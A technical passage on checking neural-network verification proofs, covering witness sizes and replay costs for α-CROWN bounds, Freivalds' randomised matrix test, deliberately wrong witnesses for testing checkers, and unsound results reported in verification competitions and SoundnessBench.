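Preprocessing may leave a gap in the other proofs too. Picid runs Marabou's preprocessing before the main search, so bounds from that stage could enter the proof as assumptions. A user can check for this by comparing the bounds that the Alethe file assumes with those that follow from the input box.

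Isac and colleagues did not compare Picid with NeuralSAT's proofs in the APTP format, because technical problems kept them from generating and checking those proofs. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster, but consider its proofs far less detailed because the checker has to call a solver again for each leaf.

### Removing unused lemmas

Marabou derives many lemmas that the final proof doesn't need. The algorithm in *Proof Minimization* finds the necessary ones by working backward from each contradiction. It uses the vector w to combine the equations, then checks the sign of each variable's coefficient in the result. A positive coefficient means the contradiction uses the variable's upper bound, and a negative one means it uses the lower bound. If a lemma supplied that bound, the algorithm keeps the lemma and examines its vector in the same way.

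In the example, the final equation has positive coefficients on g1, g2 and g3, so the algorithm keeps all three lemmas. If Marabou had also derived a3 ≤ 3 from z3 ≤ 3, the algorithm would remove that lemma, because the contradiction uses only the lower bound of a3.

Each lemma has a number that records when Marabou learned it. While examining a lemma, the algorithm considers only lemmas with smaller numbers, which prevents circular justifications. Isac and colleagues also describe two procedures that reduce the dependencies further, so the proof needs even fewer lemmas.

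A CROWN checker can similarly skip unneeded intervals, but Marabou removes unneeded lemmas during the search, before they take up space in the proof. The best version cut the average proof size by 37 to 82 per cent, depending on the benchmark, and the average checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

Picid also uses this analysis to speed up the search. If a contradiction depends on the assumed signs of only two neurons, Picid records that this pair of signs is impossible. The SAT solver can then skip every other branch with the same pair.

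### What each tool leaves trusted

| Checker | Source of the neuron intervals | Arithmetic in the check | Main things left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, for ny | ny; their proof in the file is unconfirmed | exact | Clean, and any secants the file does not prove |
| APTPchecker | the checker, from the input box | floating-point | the interval code and Gurobi |
| Imandra checker | starting intervals from the query; later changes only through checked splits | exact | Imandra and the starting intervals |
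| Carcara, for Picid | starting intervals from the query; tightened ones proved in the file | exact | Carcara and the starting intervals |

Exact arithmetic and proved intervals are separate requirements. APTPchecker derives every interval from the box, but a rounding error in its interval code or in Gurobi could make it accept a false claim. The Imandra checker has no rounding errors, but it takes the starting intervals as given, even if one is false. Adding a check of these intervals to the Marabou proofs is fairly easy, since it needs only one exact IBP pass over the original network. For a similar guarantee, APTPchecker would need exact intervals and a checkable proof from the solver for each leaf.

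APTPchecker is the only one of these checkers with published results on proofs from α,β-CROWN. Its proof format records the splits but not the optimised intervals and slopes, so the checker has to compute new intervals and solve each leaf again.

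## Witness size and checking time compared with the optimised run

Replaying an α-CROWN bound avoids the solver calls that APTPchecker makes at every leaf, but the checker needs the slopes, and a network can have far more slopes than neurons. Suppose a fully connected network has d = 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and m = 6 hidden layers with n = 256 ReLU neurons each.

### Counting the numbers in a witness

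The intervals take two numbers per neuron, or 2mn = 3,072 in total.

The slopes take much more space because each target can have its own. A neuron in layer k has n(k − 1) neurons in the layers before it. Each of these can need one slope for the target's lower end and another for its upper end. Layer k has n targets, so it needs up to 2n²(k − 1) slopes. Adding this up from layer 2 to layer m gives

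n²m(m − 1) = 256² × 6 × 5 = 1,966,080.

At 4 bytes each, these slopes take up 7.9 MB, almost four times the size of the network's weights and biases. Each output bound adds another mn = 1,536 slopes.

A witness for the forward check contains two linear functions of the input for every neuron, each with d coefficients and a constant, for a total of 2mn(d + 1) = 2,411,520 numbers, or 9.6 MB. Its size grows in proportion to the depth, whereas the number of slopes grows with the square of the depth. At this width, separate slopes take more space than linear functions in networks with eight or more hidden layers.

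Separate slopes become impractical on large networks. A network with N hidden neurons has up to N²(1 − 1/m) slopes, which is just under N² if the network is deep. For 8,192 hidden neurons, the limit that alabsystems sets for ny's exact certificates, the slopes would take up to 268 MB. For the object-detection network with 167,000 neurons in the INVPROP experiments, they would take up to about 110 GB, although a convolutional network needs fewer slopes because many of its coefficients are zero.

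### Storing fewer slopes

Sharing slopes within each target layer, as the `use_shared_alpha` option in auto_LiRPA does, divides the number of slopes by n but loosens the bounds. If the lower and upper ends still have separate sets, nm(m − 1) = 7,680 slopes remain, which take up 31 kB.

Skipping stable neurons saves space without loosening the bounds. Suppose a quarter of the neurons in each layer, 64 of 256, are unstable. Those 64 need both ends of their intervals checked and the 192 stable ones need only one, so each layer has 320 ends to check instead of 512. Each end needs slopes only for the 64 unstable neurons in each earlier layer. The total drops to 307,200 slopes, or 1.2 MB. If a fraction p of the neurons is unstable, the full count is multiplied by p(1 + p)/2. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists sparse α and sparse intermediate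 bounds as options. Both are on by default, presumably to make similar savings.

The producer can also omit slopes that a pass never uses. In the running example, the witness contains two of the four slopes that the formula allows. In the layer just before a target, the pass uses the lower line for one end and the upper line for the other at every nonzero weight, so half of the slopes there are unused. Further back, the proportion depends on the accumulated coefficients. A coefficient close to zero may have different signs in the producer's and the checker's arithmetic, so the checker needs a default, such as 0, for any missing slope.

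Storing the slopes in one byte each also reduces their size from 7.9 MB to 2.0 MB, provided that the producer rounds them before it recomputes the intervals.

With a fixed rule for choosing slopes, the witness does not need to store them. The original CROWN rule sets each neuron's slope to 0 or 1 based on its interval, so the slope is the same for every target. To avoid disagreements about the exact rule, the producer can record its choices with one bit per neuron, or 192 bytes in total.

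This suits auto_LiRPA's default mode, which optimises only the output slopes. The witness for one output bound contains 12.3 kB of intervals, 192 bytes of initial slopes and 6.1 kB of output slopes, which total less than 19 kB. For a classifier with nine rival labels, the witness grows to 68 kB. Only a run that also optimises the intervals needs the 7.9 MB witness.

| Data in the witness | Numbers | Size at 4 bytes each |
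|---|---|---|
| neuron intervals | 3,072 | 12 kB |
| slopes for one output bound | 1,536 | 6 kB |
| slopes for intervals, shared within each target layer | 7,680 | 31 kB |
| separate slopes, a quarter of neurons unstable | 307,200 | 1.2 MB |
| separate slopes, all neurons unstable | 1,966,080 | 7.9 MB |
| two linear functions per neuron | 2,411,520 | 9.6 MB |

The stored intervals take up only 12 kB and let the checker work on all layers at once. Without them, the checker could still compute the intervals from the slopes, but only one layer at a time.

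### The arithmetic in one replay

Xu and colleagues write the coefficients of a CROWN bound as a product of matrices. For the neurons in layer k, it has the form

W⁽ᵏ⁾ D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the chosen lines. The choice depends on the signs of a target's coefficients, so different targets can have different matrices D. For this reason, the checker can't compute the product for layer 5 once and reuse it for layer 6.

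The cost comes almost entirely from multiplying by the weight matrices. One end of all intervals in layer k takes k − 2 products of two n × n matrices, with n³ multiply-adds each, and one product with the n × d matrix of the first layer, with n²d. (A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition.) For both ends and all layers from 2 to m, the total is

n²(m − 1)(n(m − 2) + 2d) = 256² × 5 × 2,592 = 849,346,560,

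or about 0.85 billion. Replacing activations with lines, adding biases and evaluating corners adds only about 1 per cent. At ten billion multiply-adds per second, an illustrative speed for one CPU core, the replay would take less than a tenth of a second.

In a deep network, the n³ term dominates, so the number of operations grows with the square of the depth. Doubling the number of hidden layers from 6 to 12 multiplies this number by 3.5, to 2.98 billion. The increase is less than fourfold because the number of products with the first weight matrix grows only in proportion to depth.

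One output bound takes 528,384 multiply-adds, about the same as running the network once. The intervals therefore take about 1,600 times as many multiply-adds as the output bound they support.

Stable neurons reduce the work too. Suppose again that a quarter of the neurons are unstable and the rest are evenly split between always on and always off. The checker has fewer interval ends to confirm, and it can leave the always-off neurons out of the products because both their lines are 0. The replay then takes 0.28 billion multiply-adds.

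The `same-slope` option in auto_LiRPA also reduces the checker's work by giving the lower line the same slope as the secant. Both ends of an interval then have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants, so the checker computes each product once instead of twice. This halves the replay to 0.42 billion and needs no stored slopes, but usually gives looser bounds.

The forward check takes about 0.51 billion multiply-adds and IBP about 1.1 million, but both give looser bounds, so they are useful only when those bounds are still tight enough to prove the claim.

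### How much work the original run does

α-CROWN repeats these passes while it tunes the slopes. MathWorks gives defaults of 100 iterations for α-CROWN and 50 for each bound in the branch-and-bound search. The search can stop early if there is no improvement for 10 iterations. For a benchmark on electrical power flow, zhouxingshi, in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, sets 200 iterations for α-CROWN and 50 for β-CROWN. At the other extreme, a MathWorks example for the ACAS Xu networks uses 10 iterations, shared slopes and plain CROWN as the main bounding method.

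Each iteration computes a bound and its gradient. The weights are fixed, so the gradient of each matrix product takes one more product of the same size. An iteration therefore costs about two passes. With 100 iterations and no early stop, the counts for the example network are:

| Original run | Multiply-adds in the run | Multiply-adds in the replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain CROWN, one output bound | 0.85 billion | 0.85 billion | 1 |
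| α-CROWN with fixed intervals, one output bound | 0.96 billion | 0.85 billion | 1.1 |
| α-CROWN with fixed intervals, nine output bounds | 1.8 billion | 0.85 billion | 2.1 |
| α-CROWN with optimised intervals, one output bound | 170 billion | 0.85 billion | 200 |

The large saving appears only if the producer optimises the intervals. In auto_LiRPA's default mode, the run computes the intervals once, and the checker repeats that work. Stopping early also reduces the saving, and the ratio is 40 if a run with optimised intervals ends after 20 iterations.

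According to MathWorks, the verifier by default searches for a counterexample from 64 random starts, with 100 steps each, before it tries to prove the claim. Each step evaluates the network and its gradient, so a full search takes about 6.8 billion multiply-adds, eight times as many as the replay. If the claim is true, the search finds nothing and runs to the end. Comparing the checker with the verifier's total time would therefore overstate how much time replay saves, because the checker skips this search.

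### When checking takes longer than the original run

The ratios above assume that both programs do the same kind of arithmetic on equivalent hardware, but a checker built to be trusted often uses different arithmetic, different hardware, or both.

GPUs are well suited to the large matrix products in a CROWN pass. If the producer's GPU does 100 times as many multiply-adds per second as the checker's CPU, the 200-fold advantage of replay shrinks to twofold. A replay of the run with fixed intervals and one output bound would then take about 90 times as long as the run itself. A checker could use a GPU too, but its users would have to trust the GPU's libraries and the order in which it adds numbers.

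Exact fractions make each operation slower. A 32-bit floating-point weight has 24 significant bits. If the line slopes also have 24 bits, each layer adds 48 bits to a coefficient, which can reach 264 bits after five layers. Secant slopes increase the size further because u/(u − l) generally has a different denominator for each neuron. Adding 256 such terms can require a common denominator with thousands of bits.

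The checker can avoid these denominators by using a slightly higher line with short coefficients. Since ReLU is convex, any line that is at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u bounds it from above on [l, u]. For [−1, 2], the secant is 2(z + 1)/3, and the line 0.67z + 0.67 is valid because it gives 0 at −1 and 2.01 at 2. alabsystems doesn't publish sizes or times for ny's exact certificates, but ny's competition mode turns the certificates off to verify as many properties as possible.

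Running the calculation inside a proof assistant can take even longer. George and colleagues timed one stage of a search for a neural controller, which took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, a factor of about 80,000. That factor doesn't carry over directly to a replay, which checks a certificate instead of searching. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are faster, but Lean's kernel can't verify their behaviour, so the user has to trust that they behave as expected. In the Marabou tests, the Imandra checker took more than 800 times as long as the C++ one.

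Branching increases the stored data and the work. Most of the proof trees in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* have fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 are larger, and the largest has more than 10,000. Suppose the proof for the example network needs 10,000 leaves. If every leaf uses the root's intervals, the slopes for the output bounds take 61 MB, and the checker needs 5.3 billion multiply-adds for the leaves plus 0.85 billion for the root. The producer also has to bound the nodes it later splits, which brings the total to about 20,000 nodes. With 50 iterations at each node, it uses about 1,060 billion multiply-adds, roughly 170 times as many as the checker.

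A checker that treats each leaf as a separate problem would recheck the root's intervals 10,000 times. This would take 8,500 billion multiply-adds, eight times the producer's total. If the producer instead optimises new intervals in each leaf, the checker can't avoid this work, and the witness can grow to 79 GB.

Li and colleagues describe tens of thousands of branches running at the same time on a GPU. A checker that handles the leaves one by one on a CPU would lose the speed gained from this parallelism, even if it did far less arithmetic. It should at least process leaves in batches, since they all use the same weight matrices.

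### Testing matrix products with random vectors

The producer can save the checker most of the multiplication by storing the result of every matrix product. The checker then has to confirm that each stored matrix C really equals A·W, where W is a weight matrix and A contains the current coefficients after the checker has applied the lines. Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, does this without computing A·W:

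1. Choose a random vector v whose entries are 0 or 1.
2. Compute W·v, then multiply the result by A.
3. Compute C·v and reject if the two results differ.

Each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes about n² multiply-adds for n × n matrices instead of n³.

A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, then E = C − A·W has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The test can pass only if entry i of E·v is 0. Once all other entries of v are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of v_j makes this true. A wrong product therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent tests with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Several wrong products don't make a false acceptance more likely, because all of them would have to pass.

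In the running example, applying the secants makes the coefficients of a1 and a2 in the upper bound on z3 both 1/2, so A = (1/2, 1/2). The first weight matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the correct product A·W is (1, 0), which gives z3 ≤ x1 + 1. Suppose the producer instead stores C = (0, 0), which would lower the upper end of z3 from 2 to 1. With v = (1, 0), the checker gets 1 from A·(W·v) and 0 from C·v, so it rejects. With v = (0, 1), it gets 0 from both and misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, the two with a first entry of 1 expose the error.

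For the larger network, one round of tests on all products takes about 5.7 million multiply-adds, and 20 rounds take 0.11 billion. Including the remaining work on lines and corners, the check takes about one seventh of the work of a full replay. The stored products contain 3,317,760 numbers, or 13.3 MB, and the checker still needs the slopes. With separate slopes, the witness grows from 7.9 MB to 21 MB.

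The checker must choose the random vectors after the producer has fixed the witness. If the producer knows v in advance, it can choose an error E with E·v = 0. Deriving v from a hash of the witness makes the check repeatable, but the producer can then try many witnesses until a false one passes. With 20 rounds, this would take about a million attempts. Choosing the entries of v from a larger range is more efficient than adding rounds. If each entry is a random 32-bit integer, one round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 2³² (about 4.3 billion), and four rounds reduce this bound to 1 in 2¹²⁸.

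The test works best with exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, even a correct C usually differs slightly from A·W, so the checker would need a tolerance, which could let false bounds through. The speedup also matters most in exact arithmetic, because each multiplication is slow. But passing the test doesn't prove with certainty that a product is right. A proof assistant can prove only that the test rarely accepts a wrong product, so the checker has to compute the products in full to get an unconditional theorem.

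### The missing measurement

None of the works discussed so far reports the size and checking time of a complete α-CROWN interval witness along with the time of the run that produced it. TorchLean's test imports only the slopes and proves fewer claims than the producer. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* measures proof size in sub-proofs instead of bytes, and its checker solves each leaf again.

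A useful experiment would use fully connected networks with 2, 4, 6 and 12 hidden layers and a set of true claims for each. The researchers would run α-CROWN twice on every claim, once with fixed intervals and once with optimised ones, and log the number of iterations completed. The producer would export each successful proof in three versions, with separate, shared and fixed-rule slopes. The researchers would then record whether each version still proves the claim when replayed, because a smaller witness is useful only if it does.

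The results should split the producer's time into the counterexample search, the optimisation and the export, and the checker's time into loading and checking. Ladner and colleagues measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks, and the same method would work here. The results should also give witness sizes in bytes, before and after compression, and the number of unstable neurons in each layer.

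Two hardware comparisons are needed. The first would run both programs on the same CPU in the same floating-point format, to test the operation counts. The second would run each program as it would be used in practice, with the producer on a GPU and the checker in exact arithmetic or a proof assistant. VNN-COMP already offers machines of equal cost for this purpose, one with 32 virtual CPUs and an A10G GPU and another with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU.

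Judging by the operation counts, 100 iterations with optimised intervals should take about 200 times as long as the check on the same CPU, while a run with fixed intervals and one output bound should take about as long as the check. If the measured ratios are much lower, the researchers should first measure how long the checker spends reading the witness. Two million slopes written as decimal text can take up more than 20 MB, and parsing them may take longer than doing the 0.85 billion multiply-adds.

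## Testing a checker with deliberately wrong witnesses

A checker can accept the honest witness for the running example and still lack some of the checks described so far. Someone who has to approve it can find out by giving it witnesses with known errors:

1. Confirm that the checker accepts the unaltered witness.
2. Change one thing, and choose a claim that a known input refutes. If the checker accepts this claim, it is certainly wrong.
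3. Recompute the fingerprint for the new claim. Otherwise the checker rejects the file for its fingerprint and never reaches the part under test.
4. Remove the relevant check from a copy of the checker and run the file again. If the copy still rejects, another check is responsible, and the file doesn't test the intended one.

Step 4 catches an easy mistake with slopes. Suppose the tester sets α1 to 1.2 for the lower end of z3. The recomputed lower end drops to −3.4, below the claimed −1, so even a checker that never checks whether slopes are in range will reject the witness.

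A better test uses a slope of 1.2 for a3 and the claim 1.2(a1 + a2) − a3 ≤ 1.3. The false lower line replaces −a3 with −1.2(a1 + a2 − 1), so the activations cancel and the bound is 1.2. A checker that doesn't test the slope's range therefore accepts the claim, which is false because the left side equals 1.4 at x = (1, 0).

### The altered witnesses

Every claim in this table is false.

| Change | Claim | Check that should reject it | What acceptance would reveal |
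|---|---|---|---|
| u3 lowered to 0.2 | y ≤ 0.6 | recomputed u3 is 2 | the checker uses intervals without proving them |
| slope of 1.2 for a3 | 1.2(a1 + a2) − a3 ≤ 1.3 | slopes must lie in [0, 1] | its lower lines can lie above ReLU |
| z3 labelled always off, interval still [−1, 2] | y ≤ 0.5 | the label requires u3 ≤ 0 | it trusts labels |
| two layers' intervals swapped (second network, below) | a2 ≤ 2.5 | recomputed u2 is 3, claimed 1 | it assigns intervals to the wrong neurons |
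| β = −1 for z1 in the branch z1 ≥ 0 | a1 ≤ 0.5 | β must not be negative | it can subtract where it should add |
| right half of the split at x1 = 0 missing | y ≤ 0.5 | both children must be present | its leaves may not cover the box |
| box enlarged from ±0.4 to ±1, witness unchanged | y ≤ 0.5 | recomputed u1 is 2, claimed 0.8 | it reads the box from the witness |
| output weight changed, so y = 3·a3 | y ≤ 2.1 | output bound is 6 | it uses old weights |
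| u3 replaced by NaN | y ≤ −1 | u_new ≤ u3 must hold | NaN passes its comparisons |

The first test should cover all six interval ends, because a program that doesn't check lower ends would still reject u3 = 0.2. Lowering u3 only to 1.99999988 tests whether the checker has a hidden tolerance. If the checker skips intervals that a claim doesn't need, the test must use a claim that depends on the altered interval. The claim a3 ≥ 0 is unsuitable because it doesn't depend on that interval.

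The layer swap needs a second network because the running example's two layers have different numbers of neurons, so a checker can reject the swapped lists just by counting their entries. The running example is also too symmetrical to expose some other errors. Swapping z1 and z2 changes nothing because both intervals are [−2, 2], and the first weight matrix equals its own transpose, so it would not reveal a program that confuses rows with columns.

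Changing z2 to 2·x1 − x2 and adding a second-layer neuron z6 = a1 − 1 removes these symmetries. The correct intervals are [−2, 2] and [−3, 3] for the first layer, and [−1, 3] and [−1, 1] for the second. After the swap, z2 has the interval [−1, 1]. At x = (1, −1), the secant for that interval gives a2 ≤ 2, but a2 is 3. A checker that transposes the first matrix rejects the correct witness because it computes 3 for u1 instead of 2.

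The β test uses a1 because β = −1 gives a1 a false upper bound of 0, as it did for z1 in the section on branches. Negative multipliers can also give y ≤ 1 in the same branch, but that bound is true, so accepting it would not prove the checker wrong.

Changing a weight doesn't always invalidate a witness. If z3 becomes a1 + a2/2 − 1, all the old intervals are still provable, and the checker should accept them with a fresh fingerprint but reject them with the old one. The tester should run each weight or box change with both fingerprints, to test the fingerprint separately from the arithmetic.

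The tester can pair a NaN upper end with any false claim. If the checker rejects only when u_new > u, NaN passes that comparison, turns the secant and the output bound into NaN, and passes the final comparison too, so the checker would accept any claim. The tester should also put NaN into a slope, a β and a weight. Infinity needs a separate test because an infinite upper end is a valid bound, but it turns the secant's slope u/(u − l) into infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN.

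Some errors are in the checker's own arithmetic, so a correct witness is enough to expose them. For example, the residual output a3 + a1 can reach 3, so the claim a3 + a1 ≤ 2.8 is false. A checker that overwrites coefficients where two paths meet, instead of adding them, computes an upper bound of 8/3 and accepts the claim.

### Loose witnesses that the checker must handle correctly

A program that rejects everything would pass all the tests above, so the tester also needs witnesses with correct but wider intervals. The claim here is y ≤ 2.1.

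| Change | Output bound | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| u3 = 2.3 | 2.09 | accept |
| z1 and z2 in [−2.05, 2.05], u3 = 2.05 | 2.05 | accept |
| slopes of 1, l3 = −3 | 2 | accept |
| u3 = 2.4 | 2.12 | intervals proved, claim not proved |

If the checker rejects the first two, it may require equality or have the comparison backwards. If it rejects the third, it may not be using the recorded slopes. In the last case, it should report that the output bound is too weak, not that the interval is false or the witness unsound.

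On larger networks, a program can generate such tests. The checker must reject an interval if one end has been moved inwards past its recomputed value, even if the new end is still a valid bound. The tester doesn't need a counterexample for these cases, provided that the claim depends on the altered end.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

The verification competitions do not show clearly how often verifiers report false proofs. For the 2026 regular track, the counts by Ladner and colleagues add up to 1,135 incorrect results, a category that also includes missing counterexamples. Agate, an early-stage verifier, accounts for 955 of them. Its developer reports that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, which is unrelated to neuron intervals. The other 180 come from seven tools, and the organisers do not break them down by cause.

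False proofs can also go uncounted. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling inputs and searching near the most extreme ones. Its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless list 204 properties as proved by SobolBox and count only two of its results as incorrect.

The scoring can reward such guesses. Under the 2025 rules, which Kaulen and colleagues describe and the organisers kept for 2026, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that reports unproved claims as proved therefore gains points on average if other tools refute fewer than one in 16 of those claims.

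*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No entrant could refute any of these instances, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers by planting the counterexamples themselves. They chose a point near the edge of each input box and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained it to classify other inputs in the box correctly, including those found by a search for counterexamples. They then ran stronger searches, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point that these exposed.

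The result was 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Another 260 instances have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every proof is false. The table shows the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages, for the networks on which a verifier failed.

| Verifier | Networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
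| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | the same two | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | the same two | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | the same two | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | two vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims on the networks they supported.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, which both use to compute bounds. The mistake was in how it handled average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. auto_LiRPA treated the distance from one window to the next as equal to the window's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the error. Although the ReLU lines did not cause it, intervals computed through such a layer could also be wrong, and a checker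 that reused auto_LiRPA's pooling code could have accepted them.

Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems caused the failures, but the cause is still unknown. So neither group of failures can be traced to a wrong rule for neuron intervals.

In an additional experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested wrong intervals directly by modifying α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input box and all neuron intervals. They moved each end by a fraction s of the distance to the neuron's value at the centre of the box. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when s reached between 0.26 and 0.50, depending on the network and verifier. When they made the verifiers drop new branches at random instead, the first false proof appeared when between 38 and 45 per cent were dropped.

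The running example shows why a benchmark can miss such large errors. At the centre of the box, z3 is −1, so s = 0.25 lowers u3 from 2 to 1.25. The benchmark misses this error because CROWN's original bound is loose enough that the lowered u3 is still above the true maximum of 1. A checker that recomputes the interval would detect even s = 0.01, which lowers u3 to 1.97.

Sampling has the same weakness. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier ACT detects errors by comparing sample runs of the network with the bounds ACT computed. Running the example at x = (1, 0) would show that u3 = 0.2 is wrong, but no input would reveal the error in u3 = 1.25.

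### Failures caused by rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network that had not been built to make the verifier fail. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gave a wrong result. Rounding caused these errors, and it can affect every part of the calculation, including the neuron intervals.

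Attila Szász and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a bound can be correct in exact arithmetic and still fail for the deployed network. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of floating-point operations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to them.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The exact value is 1, so [1, 1] is a correct neuron interval. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right loses the 1 to rounding and gives 0, while subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would accept [1, 1], although the deployed neuron may return 0. To cover the deployed network, the interval has to allow for rounding in every order of addition the hardware might use.

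### Comparing two implementations

Another way to test a verifier or checker is to compare it with an independent program. This is possible for α-CROWN because both Luna, written in C++, and auto_LiRPA, written in Python, implement it. *The Luna Bound Propagator* compares the two on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 competition, with 20 optimisation steps each. On CPUs, Luna's output intervals were narrower on average for five sets, equally wide for four and slightly wider for two.

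These widths can't show which program is correct, because a narrower interval may come from better slopes or from an error. On the LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, the average width was 43.44 for Luna and 48.53 for auto_LiRPA. Luna's developers attribute differences in bound quality partly to Luna's rule that no neuron interval may get looser during optimisation. They say small implementation differences lead the two optimisers to different slopes on the ACAS Xu networks.

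Two correct intervals for the same neuron must overlap, even if the programs that computed them used different slopes. If one interval's lower end is above the other's upper end, at least one of them is wrong. But this test misses many errors, such as the interval [−1, 0.2] for z3, which is wrong but overlaps the correct [−1, 2].

Luna's test suite checks that CROWN bounds are at least as tight as IBP bounds. This check can reveal a loss of precision, but the false interval [−1, 0.2] would pass it. A correct program can also fail it, because CROWN with a fixed slope rule sometimes gives looser bounds than IBP.

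Agreement between two programs is stronger evidence when they share less code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both relied on auto_LiRPA. Luna has its own bounding code, so a simple indexing mistake is unlikely to appear in both Luna and auto_LiRPA. But both use Torch for tensor calculations and follow the same published formulas, and Luna guarantees soundness only up to rounding. Luna's published list of supported operations also doesn't include average pooling, so comparing Luna with auto_LiRPA would not have exposed the error that Zhou and colleagues found.

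A more useful comparison for testing a checker fixes the intervals and slopes and has both programs replay each bound once. Since neither program runs an optimiser, any difference beyond rounding points to an error or to a different reading of the witness format. The tester can then compare the coefficients layer by layer to find where the calculations diverge. If both programs make the same mistake, their results will still agree, so the tester should also run the false claims from the first table through both. Evaluating the network at a single input refutes each of those claims without using either program's bounds.
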